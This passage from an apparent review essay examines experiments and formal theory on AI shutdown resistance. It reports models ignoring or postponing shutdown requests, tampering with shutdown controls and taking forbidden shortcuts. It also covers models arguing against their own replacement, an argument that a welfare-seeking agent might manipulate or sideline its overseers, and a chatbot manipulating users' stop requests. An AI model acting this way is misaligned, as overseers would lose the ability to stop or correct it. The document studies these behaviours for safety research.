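A run of 1,000 successes is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. The result depends on the wording of the prompt. Palisade's own clarified prompts left some resistance, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that those prompts worked less well than the new ones in their environment. They concluded that the environment is too sensitive to instructions to reveal a mild preference for survival, if there is one.

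### Shutdown requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod* used records of agents at work rather than specially written scenarios. It cut each record at some point, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The records came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks on a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. It tested each of seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six kinds of request at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a notice that production systems had failed and needed the resources.

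The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Across all models, 0.8% of responses were non-compliant on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never went above 0.3%.

These rates were much higher in an earlier round, when the same requests arrived as plain text with no way to verify them. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was then 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with 0% under the full protocol. The experimenters also hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Anyone able to edit a file could therefore have halted Gemini, so ignoring an unverified order may be good judgement.

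The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the protocol also named a trusted operator, listed stopping among the available actions and added a reminder to each request. On Terminal-Bench, few of the responses that called a request suspicious had used the signature check.

### When a forbidden shortcut is useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to separate the causes of such behaviour. They gave agents seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The agent can either scale services down and request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit its analyses before a scheduled shutdown of its virtual machine, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls.

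Each of the seven tasks came in eight variants. Ten models attempted every variant of every task three times, for 210 runs per variant and 1,680 in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The counts below are calculated from the reported differences between variants.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
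| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The total of 86 includes 18 runs in which policy allowed the shortcut, so it overstates disobedience. Where policy forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2%). The two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

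The contrast between 17 and 1 is the most informative because the policy was the same in both variants and only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. Agents evidently took the shortcut because it helped with the task. Of the 86 records reviewed, 83 contained a shortcut aimed at the task, and in 74 of those 83 the agent had tried the official route first.

However, the models rarely pursued something just because it was useful. When the official route to new funds was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. This fits Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Thorstad adds that an agent with several goals may reject a means that serves one goal because it conflicts with another, just as most people who could use more money still wouldn't rob a bank.

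### What the citations do

*ShutdownMod* begins its argument with the sentence "Prior theory suggests that agents may resist shutdown", followed by eight references, three of them to power-seeking theorems. The theorems serve as motivation, since nothing in the method or the scoring comes from them. The list also includes informal arguments from 2008 and 2012, which would support the same sentence without the theorems. Later, *ShutdownMod* says the theoretical literature gives reasons to think that avoiding shutdown is "useful for almost any goal". This is a stronger claim than the theorems support, because "most" in the theorems can mean little more than half.

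Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make a more unusual use of Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and Kramar, and Tarsney, citing them as formal work that "gives a theoretical basis for treating the empirical question" of such behaviour as well defined. The theorems come with exact definitions of power, but the benchmark doesn't use them. It scores whether an agent took a particular shortcut, which doesn't require measuring how many goals the agent could still achieve. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also state that their results do not by themselves confirm instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. A shortcut that is useful for one task may not be useful for many goals.

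Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on the theorems in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They write that Turner and colleagues "provided mathematical validation" for the hypothesis that AI agents default to self-preservation, by showing that optimal policies preserve options. This omits the qualifier "for most reward functions", and so leaves out the agents for which shutdown is optimal. The same sentence mentions Markov decision processes, but this limits only the setting and not the range of goals.

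Their experiment also tests something different from what the theorem covers. They show a model the benchmark scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and ask whether to switch. The model answers once as the current system and once as the replacement. It shows self-preservation bias if it argues against switching when it plays the current system but for switching when it plays the replacement. Across 23 models, the rate of this bias over 1,000 scenarios ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models exceeded 40%.

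An agent whose only goal was good performance on those benchmarks should welcome the better system. Resistance therefore does not serve the stated task here, although it did with the maths problems. It might serve some other goal, but a model that simply argues for whichever role it is given would get the same score. Allowing more reasoning reduced the bias, from 76.6% to 33.2% between two versions of one Qwen model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models resist because they have worked out that survival is useful.

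Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite no power-seeking theorem. Neither does *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), in which eight models could take one, two or three points, and taking three brought a penalty such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion. The study also tested an "instrumental hypothesis", that models avoid these penalties only to earn points in later rounds.

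None of these experiments uses a power-seeking theorem in the sense defined earlier, because none has a step that would fail without one. A theorem would not have changed Rajamanoharan and Nanda's conclusion, because their question was about one environment. The omission matters more in *Beyond Mimicry*, because a theorem bears on how to interpret its final-round results.

### A theoretical paper that gets the quantifiers right

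*The Veto Variable* uses the theorems as support and states them more accurately. It notes that, under symmetry assumptions, the 2021 result covers most reward functions, "not literally all". It describes retargetability as a matter of "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent", and Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic rather than experimental. It derives its own claim separately and says the theorems only corroborate how typical the incentive is.

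That derivation concerns an agent with a "settled" goal, meaning one that expects no benefit from human intervention, either as information about its goal or as correction of its mistakes. If humans never intervened, the agent would expect to achieve *X*\* of its goal. If they intervene with probability *v* and each intervention reduces that by *L* on average, it expects *X*\* − *vL*. With *X*\* = 100, *v* = 0.1 and *L* = 60, that is 94, and halving *v* raises it to 97. The agent therefore gains from making intervention less likely, whatever its goal, provided the goal takes time and interventions set it back. The argument does not involve counting goals. *The Veto Variable* describes the claim as nearly analytic once its conditions are met, so the conclusion rests mostly on those conditions. If an agent expects its overseers to catch its errors, *L* can be negative, in which case the agent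 gains from oversight.

The paper's main contribution is to apply this to an agent that correctly aims at human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to remove humanity, but it may have a reason to capture the few people who can overrule it, by manipulating or sidelining them. Suppose the agent values the total welfare of a million people, 100 of whom are overseers. Even if capturing the overseers destroyed all their welfare, it would reduce the total by only 0.01%. On the paper's simplest assumptions, if capture recovers 1% of that total, at least 1% of the population (10,000 people) would have to be overseers before the harm to them deterred the agent.

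This requires the harm to fall only on the overseers. If rule by an unaccountable system makes everyone worse off, the harm grows with the population and the small number of overseers no longer matters. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges this exception and that researchers dispute how common settled agents are. It doesn't use the power-seeking theorems in the earlier sense either, since its derivation would hold without them.

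### What a test of the theorems would vary

The theorems predict how the share of goals favouring survival changes with the agent's situation. An experiment could test this by varying the features that the share depends on.

| Feature | Prediction | Nearest comparison in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that staying on keeps available | With more of them, more goals favour staying on | A useful shortcut against a useless one (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) |
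| How far ahead the agent looks | With more patience, more goals favour staying on | A normal round of a game against the final one (Mikaelson and colleagues) |
| Distance from training | Good behaviour in training gives less assurance in unfamiliar states | Three sources of tasks (*ShutdownMod*) |
| The goal itself | Some goals favour shutdown, but fewer than favour staying on | Shutdown before or after the task is complete (Google DeepMind) |

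An experimenter could test the effect of the number of outcomes by assigning points at random to "off" and to one, three or nine other final states. The earlier count of permutations predicts that the share of runs ending in "off" would fall from a half to a quarter to a tenth. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead kept one task and changed whether one action helped with it. Their result bears on a premise, because it suggests that agents' choices depend partly on what the choices achieve. But it doesn't test retargetability, which concerns what happens when the goal changes and the options stay the same.

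The change of instructions in the maths test comes closer to that. It raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100%, so a small change to the input redirected its choice. But the theorem requires redirection the other way, from shutdown to staying on, and it weights every permutation of the goal equally. Developers don't choose prompts at random, and they can use the same sensitivity to make shutdown more likely.

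Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the horizon. They told each model that this was the final round of the game, so it could not lose any later points by being shut down. If models avoided shutdown only to protect later points, the aversion should have weakened. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often than before. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as partial support for the instrumental hypothesis. However, the estimated effect only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test had 10 samples at each penalty level instead of 50. The smaller sample alone could explain the loss of significance.

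Mikaelson and colleagues infer from the persistent aversion that models respond to threats like deletion in ways that aren't instrumental. A power-seeking theorem would have helped here, because an agent with any goal outside the game could still lose from being off after the final round. The result is evidence against the hypothesis that models avoid such threats to earn points, but it leaves open whether they do so to serve some other goal. The experiment also tested only single choices of a number in an imagined game, where no model had a shutdown mechanism to resist.

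*ShutdownMod* varied how far into the work each shutdown request arrived. This changes the agent's remaining horizon, but the predicted effect on resistance depends on its reward function. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for each step it stays on, it would lose 6.5 in discounted reward by shutting down with ten steps left and 1 with one step left, so resistance should fall as the work goes on. If it earns 1 only on completion, it would lose 0.35 with ten steps left and 0.9 with one step left, so resistance should rise. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%, and some reward function would fit either pattern.

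The effect of distance from training remains untested. The rates of shutdown resistance in *ShutdownMod* differ between its three sources of tasks, but the interfaces and scoring rules differ too, and the paper doesn't measure how familiar each setting was to each model. *ShutdownMod* also tests only goals that the models received in their instructions, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about goals that an agent acquires in training. The limitations section of *ShutdownMod* suggests getting closer to such goals by testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals, or models told to pursue goals of their own choosing.

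### Unfinished tasks, unclear instructions and suspicion

Prioritising the task explains much of what the experiments found. Gemini always complied after it had submitted its answers. When it had advance notice of the shutdown message and still failed to comply, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. *ShutdownMod* used a separate model to label the reasons agents gave for not stopping. Putting the task first was the reason in 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. In a further 14% on SWE-bench, the agent's reason was that the work was nearly finished.

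This explanation is an alternative to a general drive to survive, but it is compatible with instrumental reasoning. An agent that stays on because it can't otherwise finish its maths problems is reasoning as the robot in the first example did. Because the experimenters picked a goal that shutdown would frustrate, the experiment can't show that most other goals would have led to the same choice. If the models also had a lasting goal of their own that survival served, one might expect them to resist shutdown even after completing the task, but they didn't. This doesn't rule out a weak goal of that kind, because an instruction to shut down could have outweighed it.

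Unclear instructions can lead a model that is trying to finish its task to keep working after a shutdown warning. In the maths test, the problems and the warning both came from the people running the test, and the original prompt didn't say which mattered more. A shutdown request in *ShutdownMod* was similarly ambiguous because it mentioned that the token budget (the amount of text an agent may process) was almost used up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated this as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But ambiguity can't fully explain the maths results, because Gemini still failed to comply in 16% of runs when the prompt said it must allow the shutdown.

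Suspicion helps explain those runs. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89% of them, compared with 33% of non-compliant runs without advance notice. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for non-compliance was a different suspicion, that the request was not genuine. It appeared in 39% of non-compliant responses. Most of these came from Qwen, and they became rarer later in the work.

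Some agents did not comply even after confirming that the shutdown request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Multiplying these shares by the overall non-compliance rates gives roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, or about 0.5%. Even this overstates resistance, because 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but then chose the action for postponing. In one of the clearer cases, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and postponed it, saying its fix was complete but not yet submitted. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and 52% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

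### From experiments to catastrophe

Thorstad sets out how these experiments might support an argument for existential risk. The argument is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that without substantial intervention some future systems probably will too, and that some will therefore probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects few critics to dispute the first two steps but raises four objections to the third, all concerning the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues: no model in it was about to cause serious harm; it was one study of one task; the resistance came largely from Grok 4, one of thirteen models; and clearer instructions removed the resistance.

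The first objection still applies to the later experiments. A human request to stop a catastrophe would also carry information that a notice in a maths test lacks, and Thorstad argues that an agent with any concern for people should take that information into account. But researchers cannot run a test in which a model really could cause a catastrophe, so the evidence will always have to come from milder cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that describing the stakes as critical made no difference to how often agents took the forbidden shortcut, though by "critical" they meant critical to the success of the task, not dangerous to people.

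The objection that the evidence comes from a single study is weaker now that *ShutdownMod* has found some non-compliance across 150 tasks and sessions, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have found related behaviour in most of their ten models. But the wider evidence also shows lower rates, which on balance helps Thorstad's case. The point about Grok 4 is only partly right, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted just as often until the prompt told them not to. Clearer instructions worked because someone had seen the problem and written a line to fix it. An operator who hasn't foreseen the conflict won't have written that line, which is why Rajamanoharan and Nanda regard the result as evidence of a risk of accidents.

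The low rates are less reassuring about agents that act before anyone asks them to stop. Solving the shutdown problem also requires that an agent not try to prevent the request. *ShutdownMod* always delivers the request, so an agent that would have talked its operator out of sending one could still score as fully compliant.

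## Causal incentives, from control incentives to shutdown instructability

An agent can avoid shutdown by disobeying a request to shut down or by preventing anyone from making one. The power-seeking theorems do not distinguish between the two, since they depend only on whether the agent ends up off. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford developed a framework that distinguishes them by tracing the causal paths from an agent's decision to its reward.

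Carey and Everitt applied this framework to shutdown in *Human Control*. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that a user who would rather leave never asks to stop. It can also ignore a request to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window.

### The chatbot's causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its utility, and the rest for facts about its surroundings. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it decides. The chatbot's diagram has seven nodes:

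- *L*, the user's latent values: 1 if the user is better off carrying on and 0 if not, with equal probability
- *M*, the chatbot's first decision: 1 if it manipulates the user and 0 if it doesn't
- *H*, the user's request: 0 for "stop" and 1 for "carry on"
- *O*, the chatbot's second decision: 0 to shut down and 1 to keep running
- *S*, the outcome: 0 if the chatbot is off and 1 if it is running
- *U*, the user's utility
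- *R*, the chatbot's own reward

Arrows lead from *M* and *L* to *H*, from *H* to *O*, from *O* to *S*, and from *S* to both *U* and *R*. One more leads from *L* to *U*, because the value of the conversation depends on what the user wants.

Carey and Everitt also give formulas for these variables. The user asks for what they want (*H* = *L*) unless the chatbot manipulates them, which reverses the request (*H* = 1 − *L*). The outcome *S* equals *O*. The user's utility is *S*(2*L* − 1), which is +1 if the chatbot runs and the user wants it to, −1 if it runs and the user doesn't, and 0 if it is off. Carey and Everitt describe the chatbot's training only in words, so the calculations below assume a reward of 1 if the chatbot keeps running and 0 if it shuts down (*R* = *S*).

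### When the chatbot has an incentive to control the request

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined what it means for an agent to have a reason to influence a variable *X*. Let *X*<sub>d</sub> be the value *X* would have had if the agent had made some other decision *d*. Let *R*<sub>X_d</sub> be the reward in a hypothetical case where *X* takes that value but nothing else responds to the change of decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, some *d* gives

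$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R\mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

where pa is what the agent knows when it decides. In the statistics of causation, this difference is known as a natural indirect effect, the part of one variable's effect on another that passes through a third. The concept therefore came into AI safety from an older field.

The definition covers a single decision, so to apply it to the chatbot we have to fix its second decision. Suppose the chatbot will obey the request (*O* = *H*) and can tell from the conversation that the user wants to leave. Its best first decision is to manipulate, which turns the request into "carry on" and earns a reward of 1. If the request had been what it would be without manipulation, the chatbot would have shut down and earned 0. The two rewards differ, so the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

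The chatbot has the same incentive with a user who wants to stay, even though its best decision is then to leave the user alone, because manipulating would forfeit the reward of 1. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the decision's effect on a variable matters to the agent's reward. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that the agent will manipulate. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) compares the definition with formal accounts of intention. On one of these, an agent intends to influence a variable if another policy would have been at least as good for it had the same effect been guaranteed anyway. The chatbot meets that test with the user who wants to leave, because manipulation would gain it nothing if the user were certain to say "carry on".

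Everitt and colleagues also proved a criterion that needs only the graph. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect the utility, so the two expectations are equal. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, they constructed formulas that produce an incentive.

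In the chatbot's diagram, the path *M* → *H* → *O* → *S* → *R* passes through the request. No arrow enters *L*, so the chatbot can't have an incentive to control what the user wants. This depends on the diagram being right. A real chatbot might change what the user wants, which would add an arrow from *M* to *L* and make such an incentive possible.

A path doesn't guarantee an incentive for every set of numbers. If the chatbot has no idea what the user wants, manipulation is as likely to lose a willing user as to keep an unwilling one. Its expected reward is 1/2 whether or not it manipulates the user, so it has no incentive to. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion also can't compare the strength of two incentives.

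### Why "intervention incentives" became control incentives

The first version of this theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), used a different concept, the "intervention incentive". An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could expect more utility given the power to set that variable however it liked. The graphical test was a directed path from the variable to a utility node, after deleting arrows from observations that an optimal agent can ignore. The test did not require a path from the agent's decision to the variable.

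An agent could therefore have an incentive to change things beyond its reach. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gave the example of a chess program, which would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. The paper replaced this concept with a "control incentive", which exists only if the agent's decision can affect its utility through the variable. The 2021 paper renamed this an "instrumental control incentive", because controlling the variable is a means of gaining utility. It kept the 2019 intervention incentive under its older name in decision analysis, "value of control".

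The chatbot shows how much the change matters. The table again assumes that it obeys at the second decision.

| | It can't tell what the user wants | It can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected reward | 1/2 | 1 |
| Intervention incentive on the request (2019) | Yes, setting it to "carry on" would raise the reward to 1 | No, the reward is already 1 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the request (2021) | No | Yes |
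| Intervention incentive on the user's values (2019) | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive on the user's values (2021) | No | No |

Everitt and colleagues describe the 2021 concept as a refinement of the value of control. This is true of the graphs, because any variable that passes the new test also passes the old one. But for a particular set of numbers, either concept can apply without the other. The last column matters more for shutdown. A chatbot that already controls the request completely gains nothing from more control, so under the 2019 definition it has no incentive, even though its manipulation works every time.

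The older concept's broader test can warn a designer about routes of influence missing from the diagram, whereas the 2021 criterion is only as reliable as the designer's list of what the agent can influence. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues conceded that an agent can do nothing about a variable it can't affect, but added that a diagram is only an approximation. For example, someone had shown that the right sequence of moves could make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code, a route that a designer would be unlikely to draw.

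### What indifference removes and what it leaves

The framework explains why utility indifference works as far as it does. With the usual correction term and a large penalty for continuing after a request to stop, the chatbot gets a total utility of 1 if it obeys, whatever the user asks for, so it gains nothing by changing the request.

Carey and Everitt describe this in causal terms. An indifferent agent makes its first decision as though no shutdown instruction could come, so the diagram of what it is optimising has no arrow from *M* to *H*. No path then leads from the decision through the instruction to the reward, so by the 2021 criterion indifference removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

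Removing this incentive does not make an agent obedient. Suppose the chatbot has no correction term and can choose its second decision freely. Since it is rewarded only for running, it keeps running whatever the user asks for. The request has no effect on it, so it has no reason to manipulate the request and therefore no control incentive.

Obedience requires a response incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define separately. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would decide differently under some change to that variable. They note that such an incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable, because the agent then reacts when someone presses it. In utility indifference, this incentive comes from the penalty for continuing to run after a request to stop, not from the correction term.

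An agent can also influence the request without an incentive to do so. In an example adapted from one that Carey and Everitt use against indifference methods, suppose flattery makes every conversation slightly more rewarding for the chatbot, and half of the users who want to leave fail to say so when flattered. Suppose also that a user's utility is −4 instead of −1 when the chatbot runs against their wishes. The indifferent chatbot flatters everyone for the small bonus and then obeys every request. Half of the users enjoy staying (+1), a quarter ask to stop (0), and a quarter stay unwillingly (−4), so the average utility is −0.5. Without flattery it would be +0.5. The harm is a side effect of flattery, and the correction term does not discourage side effects.

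### Blocking a path

Utility indifference blocks one causal route with a correction term. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They consider parts of the environment that they call "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on them. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no proper ranking of beliefs to reward, and designers might not trust themselves to write one down.

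The method has three steps. The designer picks a default action, such as not manipulating. The designer then estimates what value the delicate variable *Z* would take after that default. Finally, the agent scores each possible action *a* by the reward it would bring if *Z* had its default value:

$$R_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

where *ā* is the default action. Effects along every other path still count. If the request is the delicate variable and the user wants to leave, the default request is "stop". The obedient chatbot would then shut down and earn 0, so it scores manipulating and not manipulating equally.

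Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot fetching an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person were still on the short path, so it takes the long one. In a variant where the robot acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then uses the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this acceptable in many cases, because the robot adapts to what has happened but did not push the person to get the reward.

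Whether such an agent is safe also depends on what they call stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to damage it. The flattering chatbot fails because this property is missing, as it is in their second experiment, which simulated recommendation systems serving ten types of user. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in any topic they were shown.

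The default value is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions, so designers need a good simulator or an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, specifying how the variable normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. An example of the last option is the 2021 paper's proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes.

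### Taylor's causal indifference

Jessica Taylor had proposed a close relative in 2016. Causal indifference has the agent prepare for both requests while ignoring its own influence over which one arrives. Carey and Everitt write it as choosing the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N\mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)]$$

Here *R*<sup>N</sup> is the normal reward, *R*<sup>S</sup> is the shutdown reward, and do(*H* = 0) is an intervention that sets the request to "stop", whatever the user would have said.

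Soares and colleagues had pointed out that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to care whether other systems it builds will shut down. Preparing for both requests corrects this fault. Suppose the chatbot can launch a copy of itself that never receives requests to stop, which raises its normal reward from 1 to 1.1. With utility indifference, it launches the copy because the correction term cancels any penalty that follows a request. With causal indifference and a penalty of 10 for failing to shut down, launching the copy is worth 1.1 − 10 = −8.9 and not launching it is worth 1 + 0 = 1, so the chatbot does not launch the copy and remains able to stop.

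Carey and Everitt call causal indifference a special case of a path-specific objective, with the path from the first decision to the request blocked. The match is close but depends on reading "default" broadly. A default action would lead to the request this particular user would have made, while causal indifference gives both requests fixed weights, regardless of how likely each is. Causal indifference fits the 2022 framework if the designer may specify any distribution for the delicate variable, which Farquhar and colleagues allow.

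Farquhar and colleagues say their work generalises another of Taylor's 2016 proposals, for maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. They say that Taylor's proposal mostly covered one-step decisions, and that their version adds many time steps and interactions between the delicate variable and the rest of the environment. This is generalisation in the sense defined earlier.

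### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's own contribution in *Human Control* is to define what the agent must do, regardless of its incentives. They model a shutdown problem as a chain of five steps: the agent's first decision, a human request, the agent's second decision, shutdown and human utility. The agent's decision to obey is separate from the shutdown itself, so the model can represent an agent that wants to shut down but can't because its copies are still running. Unlike the off-switch game, the model allows any human behaviour, including irrational behaviour. A policy is "beneficial" if the human's expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level.

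A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** The agent shuts down if someone sets the request to "stop":

$$P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

2. **Vigilance.** The agent ensures, with probability 1, that the human asks for shutdown whenever the agent's behaviour would otherwise leave them worse off than shutdown would:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}^H]<\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid \mathrm{pa}^H]\;\Rightarrow\;H=0$$

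3. **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the human below the neutral level:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$$

Here pa<sup>H</sup> is what the human knows when making the request, and *U*<sub>S=0</sub> is the utility they would get if the agent were off. The intervention in the first formula means that the agent must obey even requests the human would never make. Carey and Everitt call a policy "weakly" shutdown instructable if it obeys only the requests that do arise. Without the caution requirement, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a sensible human would never ask it to stop.

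The proof that these conditions make a policy beneficial takes the human's possible states of knowledge one at a time. Call the states in which the human expects to do worse than under shutdown the bad ones. In a bad state, vigilance means the human asks for shutdown, and obedience means the agent complies, so the human gets exactly what shutdown gives. In every other state the human expects at least as much as shutdown gives, because that is what it means not to be a bad state. Averaging over all states,

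$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\;\ge\;0$$

where the second inequality is caution. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's goals, or even that it has any.

For the chatbot, we can check the conditions directly. It is always cautious, because shutdown gives the user 0.

| First decision | Second decision | User's expected utility | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
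| Respect | Obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate | Obey | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect | Do the opposite | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate | Do the opposite | 1/2 | No | Yes |

If the chatbot respects and obeys its users, it runs for the half who want it to (+1) and shuts down for the rest (0), so it averages 1/2. If it manipulates them, the users who want it to run say "stop" and the rest say "carry on". The chatbot then does the opposite of what each user says, which cancels the effect of the manipulation, so it runs for the same half of users and again averages 1/2.

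The last row shows that the vigilance condition is weaker than its name suggests, because the formula compares shutdown with what the agent will actually do. This chatbot shuts down anyway whenever running would do harm, so the user never needs to ask. Even a user it has thoroughly manipulated therefore counts as vigilant. Only the obedience condition rules this policy out.

Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that their definition allows some manipulation that Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility forbids. An agent that cured cancer could manipulate people into giving it more computing power and still be shutdown instructable, provided that letting it continue did more good than harm. They chose a behavioural definition partly because researchers can test it without access to the agent's internals. A direct formal version of corrigibility would need a theory of intention, because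 corrigibility forbids *attempts* to manipulate. Shutdown instructability also depends on both the agent and the human, so an agent that has it with an attentive user may lack it with a careless one.

### When the user changes their mind

The chatbot that manipulates and does the opposite is shutdown aligned in Carey and Everitt's terms, because it shuts down whenever the human would otherwise be worse off. They prove, by almost the same argument, that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent is also beneficial. A practical advantage of shutdown alignment is that it doesn't require constant supervision. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false, as this chatbot shows.

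They also prove that a shutdown-aligned agent is weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, it doesn't always shut down, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, and it remains suitably uncertain about the human's values. The result doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot because the chatbot isn't uncertain. It knows exactly how manipulation distorts the request, so it can work out what the user wants.

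The two kinds of agent differ when the user's values change. Turner had suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents are non-obstructive. Roughly, a non-obstructive agent wouldn't leave people worse off than shutdown would, even if they wanted something else. Michael Dennis conjectured in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to make an agent non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt turned both ideas into a theorem by proving that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

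One direction of the proof reuses the inequality above. Changing what the user wants or when they make requests doesn't affect obedience, because obedience concerns what happens when someone sets the request directly. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any policy with even a small chance of disobedience or a lapse in vigilance and construct a utility function that penalises that failure heavily enough to make shutdown better. The theorem doesn't involve caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

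If the chatbot's user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot that manipulates and does the opposite now gives an expected utility of −1, worse than the 0 from shutdown. It was safe only while it was right about what the user wanted. This is the paper's clearest argument for preferring shutdown instructability to shutdown alignment, since the two chatbots did equally well under the user's original values.

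### Three earlier methods measured against the definition

Carey and Everitt then ask what each earlier method guarantees in this framework.

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Pursuing the normal reward as if no request to stop could come leaves the human vigilant and the agent able to obey; shutdown is never harmful; both requests always remain possible |
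| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | With a large enough penalty, the optimal policy is cautious and leaves the human vigilant; some obedient policy exists |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the human's values exactly, knows what the human has observed and controls its own shutdown; the human never asks for shutdown needlessly |

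Carey and Everitt's proof of the utility indifference result relies on an earlier theorem by Soares and colleagues about how an indifferent agent makes its first decision. Without that theorem, they could not extend the vigilance assumption to the policy the method selects.

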